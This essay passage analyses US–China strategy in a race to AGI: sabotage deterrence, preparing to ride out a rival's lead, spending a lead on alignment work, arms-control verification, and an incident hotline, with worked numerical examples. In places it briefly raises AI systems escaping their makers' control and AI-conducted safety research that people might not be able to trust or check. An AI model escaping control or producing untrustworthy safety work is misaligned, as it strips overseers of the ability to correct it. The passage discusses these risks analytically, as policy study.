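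The other difference is what the attacker has to lose. If the only punishment for sabotage is sabotage in return, a country that is already losing may welcome the exchange. Mueller compares this to a chess player who trades a rook for the opponent's queen. To deter sabotage, the leader would have to threaten something worse, and the threat might not be believed.

Rendall and colleagues also cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. The proposal's supporters can reply that states will consider sabotage even if no one recommends it, so it is better to discuss the limits openly. That is a good reason to talk to China about sabotage, but not to rely on it for safety.

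### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy is an attempt to prepare without winning the race or slowing it down. They want the United States to protect the AI industry from attack and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival might field. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however the race goes, and to keep as many choices open as possible afterwards.

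In the model, such preparations lower e, because a country that can withstand a rival with better AI has less to fear from coming second. If preparation cut an American's e from 0.9 to 0.5, the confidence in China's restraint required in the trust dilemma would fall from 72% to 50%. Preparation would lower China's e too. A Chinese government that was certain to lose would accept an 87% chance of war to stop the United States if its e were 0.9, but only a 37% chance if its e were 0.5. So the United States would be safer if Chinese leaders also felt that they could survive an American success, but a racer who wants a decisive advantage is trying to make that impossible.

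Part of the work would have to happen in private companies, and Mueller expects them to resist if it makes them less efficient. Jackson (2026) gives them a reason to accept it in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, which describes AI competition as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that manages these risks well could come out ahead of one that moves faster and has more accidents.

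Someone who fully accepts the winner-take-all belief will find little comfort in the idea that the race is a marathon, or that a country can prepare to ride out the transition. If the first country to finish can end the contest, the marathon never takes place, and if superintelligence can overcome every defence, preparation won't save the loser. Preparation is most useful if the belief is partly true, so that a rival's lead would be dangerous but survivable. It does nothing to stop an AI from escaping its makers' control.

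### A lead as time for safety

The strongest argument for racing is that a country far ahead has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right, for example by doing extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The United States could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

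A numerical example, with invented chances and risks, illustrates his point. Suppose a country has a good lead and can use none, half or all of it for safety work, and that its rival's AI is safe.

| Lead spent on safety | Chance of winning | Risk of disaster from own AI | Value at e = 0.9 | Value at e = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Half | 80% | 15% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
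| All | 60% | 10% | 0.58 | 0.87 |

Even a country that dreads losing should spend half of its lead. If it has no lead, the same safety work might cut its chance of winning from 50% to 35%. With an e of 0.9, hurrying is then worth 0.40 and being careful only 0.36, so it hurries. Aschenbrenner is right that a lead can make caution a reasonable choice for people who wouldn't otherwise choose it.

The table also shows a limit to his argument, which is that the people most determined to win a lead for the sake of safety will be the most reluctant to use it up. With an e of 0.9, the country stops after using half of its lead and accepts a 15% risk, whereas with an e of 0.18 it uses the whole lead and reduces the risk to 10%.

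Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work in practice. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either frighten Beijing into accepting an American safety regime or disarm and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. The plan also needs an American government that treats safety as an important goal, and the power could tempt a would-be dictator at home.

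A country that wins the race may also have too little time to make its AI safe. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely fast around the level of superintelligence, since slower improvement would give other countries time to copy it or interfere. But safety methods that work on one system may fail on a far more capable one, and very fast progress would leave little time to find new ones. Aschenbrenner could reply that AIs doing research would speed up the safety work too. That would help only if people could trust the work, or check it quickly enough, while the AI doing it was changing.

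Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in the Kreps collection that competition had already led companies to cut corners. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. Companies had once kept finished models for months before release, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage acknowledged that some of that change came from better testing methods, but said known problems still reached customers. He added that the companies were far from able to keep out the best state-backed hackers. If a rival steals the technology, a country can lose the lead it would have used to work on safety.

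However, safety research can help even if the country doing it is not ahead. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing the results with rivals, since no country gains if another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Sharing safety methods would make a race less harmful but also harder to prevent. Suppose it cut the risk of a lone race in the worked example from 30% to 10%, and the risk when both race from 40% to 20%. With an e of 0.9, each country would get 0.44 from a race between them instead of 0.33. But racing alone would now be worth 0.90, more than the 0.80 from mutual restraint, so the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A country that wants both safety and restraint would therefore also need some way to enforce an agreement.

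### Whether speed could make the world more stable

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends fast development for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals can do or what they intend. States then assume the worst and build up their own capabilities, which alarms the others, a pattern scholars call the security dilemma. Her example is the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

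Kreps expects AGI to reduce misunderstanding once it arrives. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would respond to sanctions, a blockade or a military move. If their simulations gave similar answers, they would be less likely to go to war by mistake. She proposes that states and companies build their own simulation systems but agree on how to test them and present the results.

Kreps's case for speed doesn't support a winner-take-all race, because it depends on the race being open as well as fast. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, the amount of computing power in use and similar signs. But a country that believes the winner takes all has a strong reason to hide its progress, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to increase secrecy. Kreps admits that a state that opens up while its rival doesn't may be at a disadvantage.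 She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a secret weapon for whoever gets there first.

A shorter period of uncertainty is safer only if it isn't much more dangerous per year. Five years with a 2% chance of a major crisis each year give a total chance of about 10%, and so do two years with a 5% chance each year. A race that shortened the wait from five years to two would therefore leave the world safer only if it raised the yearly danger to less than about two and a half times its previous level.

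Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem. He argues that mutual deterrence became fairly stable because the superpowers had years to develop strategic ideas, hold talks and build confidence in each other. With AI, the balance could change in weeks or months. He fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before any leader understands it. Kreps also appeals to the Cold War, but the crises she describes ended partly because the two sides had time to learn from them.

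### Whether an agreement could hold

Aschenbrenner objects that a treaty would break down. Cold War agreements left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. He thinks an agreement to stop just short of superintelligence would be far less stable, because a country that broke it could quickly gain everything, and each side would fear that the other was about to do so.

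How often inspectors must catch cheating to deter it depends on how soon the other side finds out. In the prisoner's dilemma from the worked example, with an e of 0.9 and a 10% risk, cheating is worth 0.9 if nobody notices. If the other side notices at once and joins the race on equal terms, the cheater gets only 0.33, so cheating is worse than complying when the chance of detection is above about 18%. If the other side notices late and the cheater keeps an 80% chance of winning, the chance of detection has to be above 25%. Imperfect inspections can therefore deter cheating if they detect it early enough for the other side to respond. If a country could go from its first violation to a decisive lead before anyone could respond, no rate of detection would be enough.

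China has more reason for this fear than the United States. With about nine times China's computing power, the United States could respond quickly to Chinese cheating, while China would find it much harder to catch up with an American project that had already broken the agreement. An American who thinks a treaty would be too easy to break should therefore expect Chinese leaders to worry about cheating even more, and should want to offer them some extra protection.

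Experts disagree about whether inspections could work. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI and to have few links with the rest of the economy, conditions under which inspections have worked before. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Kreps collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look almost the same and AI is used throughout the economy. Inspectors would therefore have to see a country's military and commercial secrets.

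Vaynman and Volpe are partly discussing a different problem from Brundage. They are concerned with AI in all kinds of weapons, and they expect the leading countries to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. Their argument is strong against a general ban on military AI but weaker against a limit on the few largest training projects, which need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Brundage would account for most of each country's advanced chips, leaving little "dark compute". This would become less reliable as better algorithms let countries do more with fewer chips.

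Brundage also looks for smaller agreements that don't require either side to give up the race. Neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI, or wants terrorists to steal the most capable models. He suggests common standards for human oversight and security, visits to each other's laboratories and advance notice of major releases. Penalties for breaking the rules could begin with losing access to chips.

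The two governments took one step in this direction in September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit. According to Amodei, who welcomed the move, the White House acted to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The governments acted before an AI accident had brought them close to war, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

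A hotline could stop one side from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. It can't show whether either country is secretly racing, and Brundage warns that such channels may be too slow for a flash war unless governments prepare in advance. Aschenbrenner could fairly say that the hotline proves little about treaties, since neither country gave up any of its lead to get it. But it gives officials on both sides a reason to agree on what counts as an incident, and they would need a similar understanding to agree on what counts as cheating on a treaty.
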